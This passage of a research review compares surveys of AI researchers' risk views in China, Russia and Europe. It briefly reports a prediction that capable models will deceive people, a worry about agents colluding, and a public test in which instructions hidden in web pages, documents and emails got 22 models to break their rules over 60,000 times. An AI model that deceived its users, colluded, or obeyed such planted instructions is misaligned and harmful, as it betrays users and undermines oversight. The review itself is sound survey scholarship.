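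The surveys had too few respondents from much of the world to compare their answers. South America, Africa and Oceania together made up 1.5% of respondents in 2016, or about six people. The 72 respondents from "other regions" in 2023 are too mixed a group to represent any one region.

### The UCL sample, country by country

UCL's summer 2024 survey reached more countries. Of its 4,260 respondents, 3,765 named the country where they worked, for a total of 92 countries. The United States accounted for 25%, Britain 11%, China 8% and the European Union 29%. O'Donovan and colleagues count 714 people in 47 low- and middle-income countries, which they report as 17%. That is the share of all respondents; among those who named a country, it is 19%.

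China and India account for 60% of the 714 respondents, which leaves about 286 from the other 45 countries, or roughly six per country. China had 300 or more, so India must have had around 100. The survey therefore has usable national samples for only a handful of the 92 countries where it had respondents.

The paper reports almost no results by country. The one exception is Britain, which the team checked because they wanted to compare their respondents with the British public. The 400 or so researchers working in Britain did not differ substantially from the rest on any major issue. More than half of the sample worked in the United States or the European Union, so this mostly shows that researchers in Britain think like those in other Western countries.

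O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether particular worries were associated with gender, type of employer, optimism, belief that AGI is inevitable, or opinion of the public's understanding, but they did not test country. The fuller report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists thirteen main findings, none about differences between countries. UCL gave about 300 people in China and 900 in the United States the chance to say in their own words what worried them most. Comparing the two groups' answers would be more informative than anything AI Impacts has published by region. The paper gives no figure for Russia.

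### Surveys of scientists more generally

Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, whom they found through Web of Science, a large index of academic papers. About 8% of those invited replied. O'Donovan and colleagues say the survey compares scientists with the public and relates their views to political ideology, trust in scientific authority and news habits, but they mention no comparison between countries.

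The publisher Elsevier reports regional results, but for researchers in general rather than AI specialists. *Researcher of the Future* (2025), based on 3,234 respondents in 113 countries in August and September 2025, found that 58% had used AI for work, up from 37% in early 2024. China had the highest figure, 69%. InPublishing reports that the survey also found widening regional differences in researchers' attitudes. China's high rate of use doesn't show a lack of concern, because people who rely on a tool every day can still worry about what it will do to their profession or what others will do with it.

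### Colleagues abroad and colleagues at home

All the surveys of AI researchers share a selection problem, because researchers who publish only in Chinese, or not at all, never get an invitation. A machine-learning researcher in Shanghai who publishes at NeurIPS reads the same papers as one in Seattle, has to satisfy the same reviewers, and may have trained in the same laboratory. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that their questionnaire was available only in English and that everyone they invited had published in English.

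If working in the same international field makes people think alike, these surveys understate the differences between countries. The close agreement on the worst outcome would then be weak evidence about researchers who work only in their own countries. The disagreement on dates would be stronger evidence of a real difference, because it persists despite that influence. But the surveys could also overstate the difference on dates. The Asian students who go into machine learning and publish at the top conferences may be unusually confident about the technology, even compared with others at their universities. Some of the gap would then come from who joins the international field, and it might not appear among Asian researchers in general.

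Comparing Asian researchers who moved abroad with those who stayed could help show whether colleagues shape people's views. If the emigrants gave later dates, closer to the North American ones, that would suggest they do, though those who leave may have differed from the start. AI Impacts has not published this comparison. People educated in different places may also read the same English question differently. Tahaei and colleagues' criticism of public surveys, based partly on a trial survey in six countries, may also apply here, since researchers can interpret a phrase such as "extremely good" for humanity in many ways.

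An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), offers a small test of whether recruiting through a national body changes the answers. Four groups answered the same questions in 2012 and 2013, including members of the Greek association for AI, who were recruited through the association rather than an international conference. All four groups were asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2050 among both the Greek members and the world's most-cited AI authors, and 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. People from conferences on AGI differed most, with a median of 2040.

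On this question, attending a conference about human-level AI was associated with a bigger difference in answers than belonging to a Greek association. The Greek members put the year by which human-level AI was 90% likely at 2093, against 2070 for the most-cited authors. But Greece is one small European country, and the question covered only timing, not risk. The result may not apply to China or Russia, where researchers can spend a whole career working and publishing in their own language, which is much harder to do in Greek.

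## What do Chinese researchers and students say about AI risk?

Polls in China include a wider mix of people than the international surveys do, but two of them seem to contradict each other. In 2021, 68% of 1,032 scientists, engineers and others said strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity. In 2024, only 17% of 1,028 students at China's two leading universities agreed that AI could threaten the human race. Both polls used convenience samples, and most respondents were not AI practitioners.

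### The strong AI survey of 2021

The first result comes from Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist who co-led the World Internet Conference report, ran the poll from 18 May to 14 July 2021 through two centres he leads. One belongs to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the other is the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence. The results came out in May 2023.

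The team posted 13 questions online for anyone to answer anonymously and shared the link on WeChat, China's main messaging app. They also invited 63 eminent scientists through four Chinese research bodies. AI scholars made up 14% of the participants and people in AI research and development 15%, together about 300 practitioners. Another 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% in other professions. Many participants probably had some link to Zeng's circle, which is especially interested in the ethics of AI.

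The survey defined strong AI as covering both AI that can do everything humans can and superintelligence that surpasses them in every respect. Although 68% thought it would pose an existential risk, 77% thought it should be developed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of participants held both views. About 69% also expected strong AI to be able to live in harmony with humans. Most participants could name a benefit, most often higher productivity. AI Impacts' 2023 survey also found this mixture of hope and fear, so it isn't peculiar to China.

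When Zeng and Sun asked people to describe the risks of strong AI in their own words, the most common worry was that humans would be unable to control it. Many also mentioned unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. Their account of the answers doesn't mention misuse, which was a leading worry in the answers to University College London's open question. But the London team asked about AI in general, while Zeng and Sun asked about machines that surpass humans in everything, which naturally makes people think more about the machines than about criminals who might use them.

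AI specialists were less likely than other participants to see an existential risk. Among the eminent scientists, 72% saw one, but in a group of about 60 that is only two more people than the overall rate would give.

### Large-model researchers, April 2023

Zeng, Sun and two colleagues ran another online poll after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports the answers of 566 people by 4 April 2023. It comes closest of these polls to a survey of practitioners because it gives separate figures for people who work on large AI models.

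Of the large-model researchers, 46% opposed the pause, compared with 31% of all respondents. Another 30% of all respondents thought a pause wouldn't work. The percentages for the large-model researchers are consistent with a sample as small as 70 people, so the exact 46% figure means little. People who opposed the pause may still have seen danger in AI, and 81% of the large-model researchers wanted a compulsory ethics and safety framework for large models used in public-facing services.

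Supporters of a pause gave reasons including the opacity of large models, loss of control, misuse, unemployment and threats to human existence. Opponents said that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks or that nobody could stop the research, and some thought large models were overrated. Overall, 86% of respondents expected continued work on large models to be good for society. As in 2021, people outside the AI field were more worried than people in it.

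### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University, April 2024

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) polled 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, beginning on 18–20 April 2024. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published the results. Corvino and Li, both affiliated with Peking University, recruited volunteers on each university's "Treehole", an online forum open only to current students, and paid each a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80). They could not ensure that the volunteers were representative of all students at the two universities.

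These were students in general, not AI students. Many will become influential, and some will build AI, but the article doesn't separate computer science students from those in other fields, such as history.

Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7% disagreed. When they ranked seven AI risks, the largest share, 27%, put surveillance or loss of privacy first. Existential risk had the second most first-place choices, followed by misinformation. When Corvino and Li counted the full rankings, surveillance still led, but misinformation moved ahead of existential risk. Economic inequality, political tension, bias and the welfare of AI systems came lower. The reported options didn't include cyberattacks or job losses.

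In another question, the students ranked possible causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

Corvino and Li conclude that these students worry less about AI's existential threat than people in the United States and Europe do, but a survey of US adults by Rethink Priorities, an American research group, weakens that comparison. The students ranked AI last among causes of extinction, and so did the US adults when asked almost the same question. Corvino and Li also copied a question about worry in daily life word for word from that survey. About 49% of the students chose one of the less worried answers, compared with 72% of the Americans. Even with the 20% of students who were neutral or uncertain added, the students' share is still below the Americans'.

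The gap is larger on whether AI could threaten the human race. 17% of the students agreed that it could, while 44% of US adults in a similarly worded YouGov poll thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. But the two surveys used different answer scales, and students at elite universities differ from US adults in age and education as well as nationality. American students would be a better comparison, but the Harvard poll used a different question.

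### Four questions about catastrophe

The answers in the table depended a lot on what people were asked to judge. The table includes a March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet. More than two-thirds of the poll's respondents were under 35, and it is unclear what "loss of control" meant in the question.

| Who answered | Fieldwork | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,032 people, about 29% of them in AI | May–July 2021 | Whether strong AI poses an existential risk | 68% said it does |
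| Respondents to The Paper's poll | March 2024 | Whether continued AI development might lead to loss of control | 63% agreed |
| 1,028 Tsinghua and Peking University students | April 2024 | Whether AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed |
| The same students | April 2024 | The likeliest causes of human extinction | Misaligned AI came last |

The strong AI survey and the students' extinction ranking are compatible. Zeng and Sun asked whether a hypothetical technology would be dangerous, while Corvino and Li asked how AI compares with other dangers, some of which already exist. A student might give nuclear war a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, a pandemic 8%, climate change 7%, a natural disaster 6% and misaligned AI 5%. This student would rank AI last but could still say that strong AI poses an existential risk.

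The only AI risk in the ranking was also misaligned AI, so a student who feared that a military AI system would start a nuclear war might reasonably have voted for nuclear war. Existential risk did much better when students compared it only with other AI risks, as we would expect if they thought AI was less likely than the alternatives to cause extinction but still a serious worry.

The 17% is harder to reconcile with the 68%, because the students were judging AI by itself. Part of the explanation is that Zeng and Sun asked people to suppose that strong AI exists, and many of the students doubted that it ever would. Only 50% agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, while 33% disagreed. If 68% of those who agreed had seen an existential threat, and none of the other students had, the total would have been 34%, still twice the actual figure.

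The wording may account for some of the remaining difference. The published question asks "how worried" students are that AI could threaten the human race, but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement that it could. Someone who thought the threat was possible but remote might have disagreed because they weren't worried, but could still have told Zeng and Sun that strong AI poses a risk. The respondents also differed in age and occupation, and ChatGPT made AI familiar to most students in the three years between the polls. The students may really have been less afraid, but the two results can't show by how much.

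One apparent difference between the polls comes from a misreading. In the strong AI survey, 89% of participants chose one of the dates offered for strong AI's arrival, including 2050, the most popular choice. That total includes nearly everyone who thought strong AI would arrive at all, but Corvino and Li write that around 90% expected it only after 2120. Zeng and Sun's own summary is easy to misread this way, and they use the figure to suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later than scholars elsewhere. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, and AI Impacts found the opposite among researchers who had studied in Asia.

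### What senior scientists say in public

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have warned of catastrophe. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. The computer scientist Andrew Yao said in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and called for attention to existential risks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Californian safety organisation MIRI, quotes both statements.

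Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports a warning from Zheng Nanning that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control. Zheng had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April. At a meeting alongside the conference, senior Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement calling for "red lines" that AI must not cross.

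These warnings show that some leading Chinese scientists fear losing control of AI, but not how common that fear is among less senior researchers. A researcher who sees no such danger has little reason to give a speech about it. People who collect these statements also select among them. MIRI, which campaigns on extinction risk, was looking for signs that China wants to coordinate. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three scientists who had been among the most vocal on safety: Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's concern about AI safety to a small group of scientists who promoted it to policymakers.

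Foreign readers can misunderstand even a clear warning. In 2022 Zhang said of AI that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Zhang was talking about how hard it is to make neural networks behave predictably, which is closer to a worry about unreliability than to one about machines that nobody can switch off. At the time, Zhang dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons and was more concerned about deepfake fraud. But Zhang has also warned that we will lose control of machines more intelligent than we are, and so could be cited as an example of either worry. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which is a commercial reason to talk about safety.

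*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes a good case that the scientists' warnings aren't meant to impress foreigners. Most of the warnings it quotes come from Chinese speeches and articles that were meant for Chinese audiences and that nobody promoted in English. Zhou's laboratory also does some of China's best work on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Huang's academy has produced much less safety research, although Huang signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Some scientists may still want to appear farsighted to colleagues abroad, and a few may be repeating an official message.

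The strong AI survey isn't an independent check on these public statements, because Zeng ran it, and Huang took part in the early discussions and helped the team reach other organisations. If people who already listened to these two scientists were more likely to answer, the survey would make their views look more common than they are.

Journalists looking for scepticism have also found it. Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reports that doomsday warnings seem remote and distinctly Western to many in China. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority. Policymakers and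 think tanks don't represent AI researchers any better than famous professors do, but these accounts show that choosing different sources can easily produce a different "Chinese view".

Interviews with less prominent practitioners have mostly been about other subjects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Di Di, who compared practitioners in China and the United States. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese practitioners were more hopeful and saw big data and AI as a way to narrow income gaps between regions. This fits the optimism in the polls, but it doesn't show whether those practitioners feared misuse or loss of control.

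### Could respondents speak freely?

Corvino and Li warn that people in authoritarian countries may give pollsters the answers they think are approved. Their survey was anonymous in that they published no names, but students had to supply a WeChat ID to be paid. On the two political questions that most concerned Corvino and Li, 85% of students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI and 61% thought safe development required cooperation with the United States. (A summary at the top of the article misprints these figures as 31% and 7%.) Both answers match government policy, though support for regulation is also high in American polls, where respondents have no such reason to be careful.

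One of the survey's authors later said in an online discussion that the students they spoke to didn't seem at all worried about taking part, and that most were amused because private surveys are so unusual in China. The author called this only an impression, and anyone who was nervous could have ignored the invitation. The team hadn't asked any official body for approval, and nobody gave them trouble.

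The answers themselves are slightly better evidence. Students ranked surveillance as their top AI worry, even though it is a delicate subject in a country whose government watches its citizens closely. Some may have been thinking of data collection by companies, which is safer to criticize. Still, a student trying to avoid any risk could easily have chosen misinformation instead.

Fear of contradicting the government also probably doesn't explain the low figure on extinction. By April 2024 a student could repeat the warning without challenging the government. A few months earlier, Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had lectured Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI, had written about possible human extinction in Communist Party newspapers. Caution is more likely to have raised the figure for optimism, because the government promotes AI as a source of growth. Some of the 80% who expected more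 good than harm may have been less sure than they said. Corvino and Li don't report using any of the techniques for estimating how many people hide their opinions.

For *Navigating ethical boundaries*, Di and Nishikawa interviewed 98 technology workers in China and the United States about conflicts between their own values and their companies' use of data and algorithms. One common response was to compromise on personal ethics. An engineer in either country who does this may have worries that colleagues never hear.

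### Newer evidence

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a poll of Chinese AI practitioners with fieldwork in 2025 or 2026, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, follows the subject closely, but no such poll appears in the headlines of its *AI Safety in China* newsletter from May to October 2026. The results above therefore describe what people believed between 2021 and 2024.

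Opinion may well have changed since then. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese papers on AI safety rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50–60 a month by mid-2026. More researchers must now know the arguments about misalignment and loss of control. The increase doesn't show that most of the profession accepts them, because China has a very large number of AI researchers and some of the growth may be a response to funding or regulation. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese AI companies treat safety mainly as compliance with rules.

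Chinese officials and business leaders also talk about the danger more openly. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that a new government safety framework warns that AI development may speed itself up. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference that countries must guard against loss of control. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, describes this as Xi's first known reference to that risk for AI in particular, but cautions that he may not mean the same thing by "loss of control" as the safety community does.

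The speech will make future polls harder to interpret. An engineer who tells a pollster that AI might escape human control is now also agreeing with the president, so a rise in such answers could reflect greater worry, a change in what seems safe to say, or both.

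## What do Russian developers and scientists say about AI risk?

The Russian evidence described below consists of a long foresight report from November 2025, interviews with 30 scientists, and several polls in which companies asked IT workers about AI at work. These sources contain a fair amount about errors, lost skills and fraud, but almost nothing about whether Russian developers expect humans to lose control of AI. Pollsters in China have asked people directly whether AI could threaten humanity, but none of the Russian studies reports how AI developers answered such a question, or what laws they would like.

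In November 2023, before any of these studies, the Expert Institute for Social Research (ЭИСИ), a Russian think tank, published a forecast for a Moscow AI conference. The forecast, *Искусственный интеллект (ИИ) политики для будущего* ("AI: Policies for the Future"), lists among people's fears that superintelligent systems may not share human values and that humanity could lose control of its own future to self-improving machines. For public opinion, though, ЭИСИ relied on American and British polls. In the British poll, 29% said that advanced AI would try to take over or destroy human civilisation.

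### The AI Alliance's foresight report

The largest Russian study is *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (2025) ("Horizons of Artificial Intelligence"), a forecast of the next ten years of AI research. It comes from a-ai.ru, the site of Russia's AI Alliance, an association of technology companies. The organisers held 32 in-depth interviews and 21 foresight sessions in 2025, and they report that more than 270 scientists from 36 countries took part.

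Experts qualified mainly by publication record. Each needed an h-index of at least 15, which means at least 15 papers with at least 15 citations each. They also needed two papers since 2020 at top-ranked AI conferences, or a substantial number in leading journals. These rules favour senior academics and exclude engineers who build chatbots but don't publish.

The participants were also not all Russian. The report lists ten sessions in Russia and twelve abroad (one more than its stated total), in places such as Shanghai, Havana, Jakarta and Marrakesh. Its map of participants' countries doesn't include the United States or Britain. The report is therefore a useful source on opinion outside the English-speaking world, but a poor one on Russian opinion, because the editors don't report the Russians' views separately.

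The interviews collected each expert's own judgements. In the sessions that followed, working groups discussed research topics carried over from a similar exercise in 2024, to find disagreements and reach a consensus. The organisers recorded more than 60 hours of discussion and interviews and used AI to identify the main themes. Prominent scientists then wrote up the consensus in ten chapters, each of which was in principle to have two editors.

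The acknowledgements thank the Russian government and the Ministry of Economic Development for their support, and Sberbank for helping to organise the project. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that also develops AI, including the chatbot GigaChat, employs eight of the nine people on the team that produced the final report. One of them, Andrey Neznamov, is also general secretary of the international alliance behind the project and worked on the chapter about society.

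### Safety, trust and explainability

The chapter on safety divides its subject into four themes. An appendix then breaks these into 30 research tasks.

| Theme | What it covers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stopping models from producing false, illegal or socially unacceptable results | 8 |
| Explainability | Showing people why a system reached its decision | 8 |
| Secure development and operation | Protecting software, training data and models from flaws and attacks | 9 |
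| Defence against AI-enabled hacking | Countering cyberattacks, social engineering and deepfakes | 5 |

The editors number these themes but don't rank them. They highlight that 27% of the chapter's topics concern aligning AI's goals with human ones. That figure matches the eight alignment tasks out of 30 and depends on how finely the editors divided each theme. It is not the share of experts who put alignment first. Secure development has slightly more tasks than alignment.

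"Alignment" also has a broader meaning here than in the safety community. The chapter mentions aligning goals, but mostly describes harmful output: statements that are unreliable, break the law, conflict with society's values or help someone commit a crime. A chatbot that gave a user banned information would count as a failure of alignment, even if it did what the user asked. In the terms used so far, much of this is unreliability or misuse. Counting mentions of alignment would therefore overstate how much the chapter discusses AI systems with aims of their own.

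The discussion of agents comes closer to that problem. a-ai.ru proposes that an agent's alignment should cover whole chains of actions, and that this should include checking, before the agent uses a tool, whether its intentions are safe and what side effects might follow. This could catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal, as well as one that a criminal had hijacked.

The chapter's most detailed evidence is about the hijacking of AI models. In a large public test, people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and got them to break their rules more than 60,000 times. Instructions hidden in web pages, documents and emails worked especially well. The chapter also cites crashes of self-driving vehicles and discrimination in hiring and lending. Arutyun Avetisyan, who worked on the chapter, directs an institute for system programming at the Russian Academy of Sciences, which may partly explain the attention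 to secure software. The chapter also switches freely between safety and security, and Russian uses the same word for both.

Its first, more fundamental research challenge is that AI has developed largely by trial and error, and without a rigorous theory of machine learning nobody can say where current methods stop being safe. The editors add that engineers can't make modern models fully interpretable without making them work less well. Many in the safety community would agree with both points, though the editors conclude that researchers should aim for enough explanation to justify trust.

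The appendix gives two dates for each task, on a scale from 2025 to beyond 2035. The first is when the experts expect a breakthrough, and the second is when they expect the problem to be solved, with no important discoveries left to make. These dates forecast scientific progress and don't measure how dangerous the experts think failure would be. A late date for an alignment task could mean that they think it is difficult or that too few people work on it.

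### AGI and loss of control

The chapter on AGI describes it as a loosely defined goal that several lines of research will approach gradually. Over the next three to five years, the experts expect the fastest progress in AI agents and in systems that keep learning after their initial training. The main problems they see are invented facts, weak self-checking, high costs and a shortage of data. The chapter discusses safety most directly in relation to robots, which may behave well in a simulator but make mistakes around people.

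None of the chapter's five challenges is about humans being unable to stop an AI system. The appendix lists detecting and managing "misleading behaviour" as a task, but doesn't explain whether this means deliberate deception. Another chapter, on machine-learning methods, presents AI systems that improve themselves without constant human supervision as a way to speed up progress. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* saw danger in a similar prospect. The chapter on agents is more cautious. It warns that agents might collude or carry out coordinated attacks, and calls for formal guarantees against catastrophic failures.

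Of the chapters on safety, AGI and society, only the society chapter mentions loss of control by name. A short passage on how AI agents affect human thinking warns of risks ranging from losing control over what these systems do to being unable to understand their decisions. It proposes studying the long-term effects and working out rules for safe use. Later the chapter suggests a "right to refuse" to deal with AI systems.

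The chapter gives much more space to other social harms. Participants worried that automation would destroy jobs and concentrate wealth in large corporations, and that poorer countries would supply data for AI without helping to develop it. The chapter also warns that language models carry the assumptions of particular cultures and could threaten the identity of others. It treats this as a matter of human security, but doesn't treat losing control of AI that way.

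The report ends with three main conclusions, none of them about danger from AI: better AI will require improving algorithms, software and hardware together; agents and hybrid systems are replacing passive assistants; and shortages of energy and good data threaten further progress.

### What the consensus can hide

Loss of control barely appears, but this is only weak evidence that the participants dismissed it. Each chapter had to list challenges that "stimulate or limit" the development of its field, so risks mattered mainly as obstacles to progress. A scientist who thought the field should slow down would have had no obvious place to say so. The sessions also began from an existing list of research topics, which made it easier to refine an old concern than to add a new one.

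Without individual ratings, readers can't tell how many of the 270 scientists believed that loss of control was a real risk from AI. If 90 of them thought it was the gravest risk and the other 180 thought it was science fiction, an editor looking for common ground could reasonably have written the same chapters. The chapters could also have looked the same if no participant believed in the risk and an editor had mentioned it for completeness.

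Participants in the Russian exercise spoke in front of colleagues, at events with government and corporate backing, whereas the Delphi panel run by Saeri and colleagues was anonymous. Some may have kept unpopular opinions to themselves, particularly if they hoped for funding from a sponsor. There is no evidence that anyone did, and the method gives no way to check.

The report is better evidence of the research programme that major Russian institutions were willing to endorse. In that programme, safety largely means making AI dependable enough for hospitals, transport and government to use. The safety chapter also presents trustworthy AI as a key part of "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own technology.

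### Thirty scientists on AI in research

*ИИ в российской науке* ("AI in Russian Science"; Стрельцова, Юдин and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 individual interviews with scientists, each about an hour long, from June to October 2025. The Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, conducted them as part of its state-commissioned research. The team selected leading scientists by their publications in Scopus, an index of academic papers, and sent almost 400 personal invitations, of which about 8% were accepted. Many of those who refused said that they had no experience with AI or didn't feel expert enough to discuss it, so the interviews probably overrepresent people who find AI useful.

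Most of the 30 were not AI developers. Fourteen worked in the natural sciences, five in the social sciences, four in medicine, four in engineering and three in the humanities. Several trained their own models. For example, a linguist used neural networks on recordings of dialects, and a medical team combined brain scans with genetic data. The group also included archaeologists who had only experimented with chatbots.

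The scientists mentioned benefits far more often than risks. Стрельцова and colleagues describe them as moderately concerned, mostly about possible future problems. The scientists' most common worry was that people who relied on AI would lose the ability to think critically. A medical researcher complained that a master's student could no longer write connected prose, only bullet points in the style of ChatGPT. A chemist feared that if scientists let AI draw their conclusions, they would produce less work that went beyond existing theories.

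Some also expected AI to produce a flood of papers. A mathematician who already struggled to keep up with new research on AI predicted a complete "collapse" if automatic generators began adding to it. An economist imagined a scientist under pressure to publish using AI to write 30 papers instead of ten, none of which anyone would read. Others pointed to breaches of research ethics, such as publishing AI-written articles without checking them. A few thought AI would widen the gap between scientists who had access to it and those who didn't.

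The interviewers asked about AI's effects on scientists and their teams, so it isn't surprising that the scientists didn't mention war, fraud against the public or human extinction. The same publication reprints results from a 2023 survey by the journal Nature, in which scientists from many countries rated wider dangers. They were most concerned about the spread of unverified information. Two-thirds thought concerns about AI weapons were well founded, while an existential threat from AI was among their least common worries. The interview guide for the Russian scientists had no comparable question.

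The scientists' general view of AI hints at how they might have answered. They saw it purely as a tool, and many doubted it would ever solve creative scientific problems. In Field's poll of AI experts, those who saw AI as a controllable tool worried less about catastrophe than those who saw it as an agent. The same may be true of the Russian scientists, but they were mostly judging the chatbots and specialist programs they used in 2025, and some may have changed their minds since.

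They also disagreed about what counts as AI. One called the term a journalistic cliché, and another said it could cover anything down to linear regression, a standard method for fitting a line to data. A pollster asking these scientists whether "AI" could escape human control would have to specify which kind.

For some, getting the technology was a more immediate problem than its dangers. Sanctions had made it hard to pay for ChatGPT or buy the graphics cards needed to train models. One scientist said an order for cards took six months to arrive. The group also saw little point in banning AI from research.

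### What companies ask IT workers

Evidence of what Russian programmers think about AI risk comes mainly from polls by companies that sell AI services, employ technical staff or help other firms recruit such staff. The recruitment site hh.ru and the company QTIM surveyed about 500 IT specialists. www1.ru's *IT Professionals in Russia Confident That Artificial Intelligence Will Not Replace Them* reports that 79% named fraud and leaks of confidential data as their main fear. Respondents worried more about deepfake fraud than about being replaced by AI.

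This resembles the order in University College London's survey, where malicious use came ahead of jobs. But the 79% is hard to interpret because www1.ru doesn't give the question's wording or the list of answers. If respondents had to choose between job loss and everything to do with fraud and leaks, a large majority for the second option would be less striking. According to the article, 59% of respondents were aged 45 to 54, which is surprisingly old for the industry.

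A poll by the IT company K2 Tech found more concern about the quality of work. Of those polled, 67.5% said that AI often made mistakes, 61.2% worried about losing professional skill and 54.5% worried about weaker critical thinking. Scientists interviewed by the Higher School of Economics had similar worries about skill and critical thinking. K2 Tech's summary doesn't include the sample size or fieldwork date, but the popularity of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek among respondents suggests 2025 or later.

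The best-documented of these polls comes from Cloud.ru, whose customers run AI services on its computers. Королев, Миндзаева and colleagues (2025), in *Доверие к AI среди IT-специалистов* ("Trust in AI among IT Specialists"), surveyed 532 people online in December 2024. When asked "How much do you trust AI?", 62% gave a score of 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Software developers averaged 4.18. Developers of AI and machine-learning systems averaged 3.82, but there may have been only about 40 of them.

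Respondents also answered a separate question about the main drawback of using AI "in your everyday life or work". A quarter saw no drawback. The most common complaints were excessive dependence on technology (21.5%) and reduced personal effectiveness (16.1%), followed by lost skills and lower creativity (12.8% each). Another 11.6% felt they lacked control over processes managed by AI. Because the question was about everyday use, this more likely reflects a programmer's unease about an automated task than a fear that nobody could switch the system off.

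| Poll | Respondents | Fieldwork | Leading worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Королев and colleagues, for Cloud.ru | 532 IT specialists in Russia | December 2024 | Dependence on technology, reduced effectiveness |
| hh.ru and QTIM, reported by www1.ru | About 500 IT specialists | Not given | Fraud and data leaks, ahead of job loss |
| K2 Tech | Number not given | Not given | Errors, lost professional skill, weaker critical thinking |

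The polls' results conflict even on simpler questions. About 46% of Cloud.ru's respondents trusted Russian AI services more than foreign ones, and only a minority preferred foreign services. In the hh.ru poll, 89% said they would choose foreign neural networks over Russian ones. Someone might trust a Russian model more with their data yet choose a foreign one because it is more capable. But such a large difference suggests that the two polls reached different kinds of people. Neither is a sound basis for saying what Russian IT workers in general fear.

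Королев and colleagues also found an average trust score of 4.16 among people who thought their employer favoured AI, and 1.87 among those who thought their employer disapproved. They conclude that a supportive employer makes staff trust AI more. But people who already trust AI may look for jobs at companies that use it, or may assume that their managers share their enthusiasm. Some may also have given the answer they thought their employer would like.

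Other company polls focus even more narrowly on the workplace. In MTS AI's *Практика использования искусственного интеллекта в разработке ПО* ("The Use of AI in Software Development"), 556 people in Russia and neighbouring countries described their employers' rules on AI coding tools, and 9% said their company banned outside tools altogether. ITMO News' *Bare minimum* cites a poll in which 75% of IT specialists used AI to write code. A company that wants to sell such tools or manage their use has much more reason to ask about errors, data leaks and skills than about whether a future system might resist being switched off.

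Cloud.ru nevertheless concludes that the popular "myth" of AI enslaving humanity and taking over the world has no wide following among professionals, and that the IT community is ready for AI that carries out tasks by itself. But none of its published survey questions is about a takeover. Its respondents may well think the idea absurd, but their high trust in a coding assistant doesn't show that. A Russian programmer who worries mainly about fraud could still give human extinction a 5% chance, as AI Impacts' respondents typically did.

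## What do researchers in continental Europe say about AI risk?

In early 2023, the most detailed survey of AI researchers in continental Europe asked 119 academics, most of them in Germany, to rate 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Criminal misuse got the highest risk score, followed by AI that knows everything about the respondent and AI that determines warfare. Humans losing control of AI came 18th, and AI destroying humanity came 23rd.

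The other evidence is limited to 25 interviews about privacy, a local German survey from 2019 and a panel of nine Ukrainians. None of these studies polled practitioners across France, the Netherlands, the Nordic countries or Poland, or the members of a European AI society or developers' association, so those groups' beliefs remain unclear.

### The Aachen survey

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the views of academics who research AI with those of 1,100 members of the German public. The team works at RWTH Aachen University, and the German Research Foundation funded the study. They contacted about 450 AI researchers worldwide, starting with their own academic networks and adding authors of recent papers and speakers at AI conferences, and encouraged people to forward the invitation. After they removed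 unsuitable and hurried responses, 119 remained, with 77 from Germany, 10 from the Netherlands and fewer than ten from any other country.

This was a convenience sample, and only 57 of the 119 respondents called themselves experts or recognised authorities on AI. Another 51 said they were well informed, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge. The median respondent had five years' experience and five publications.

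The members of the public came from a commercial survey panel and roughly matched the German population in age, gender, region and social status. The public answered in German and the academics in English, so some small differences may come from translation.

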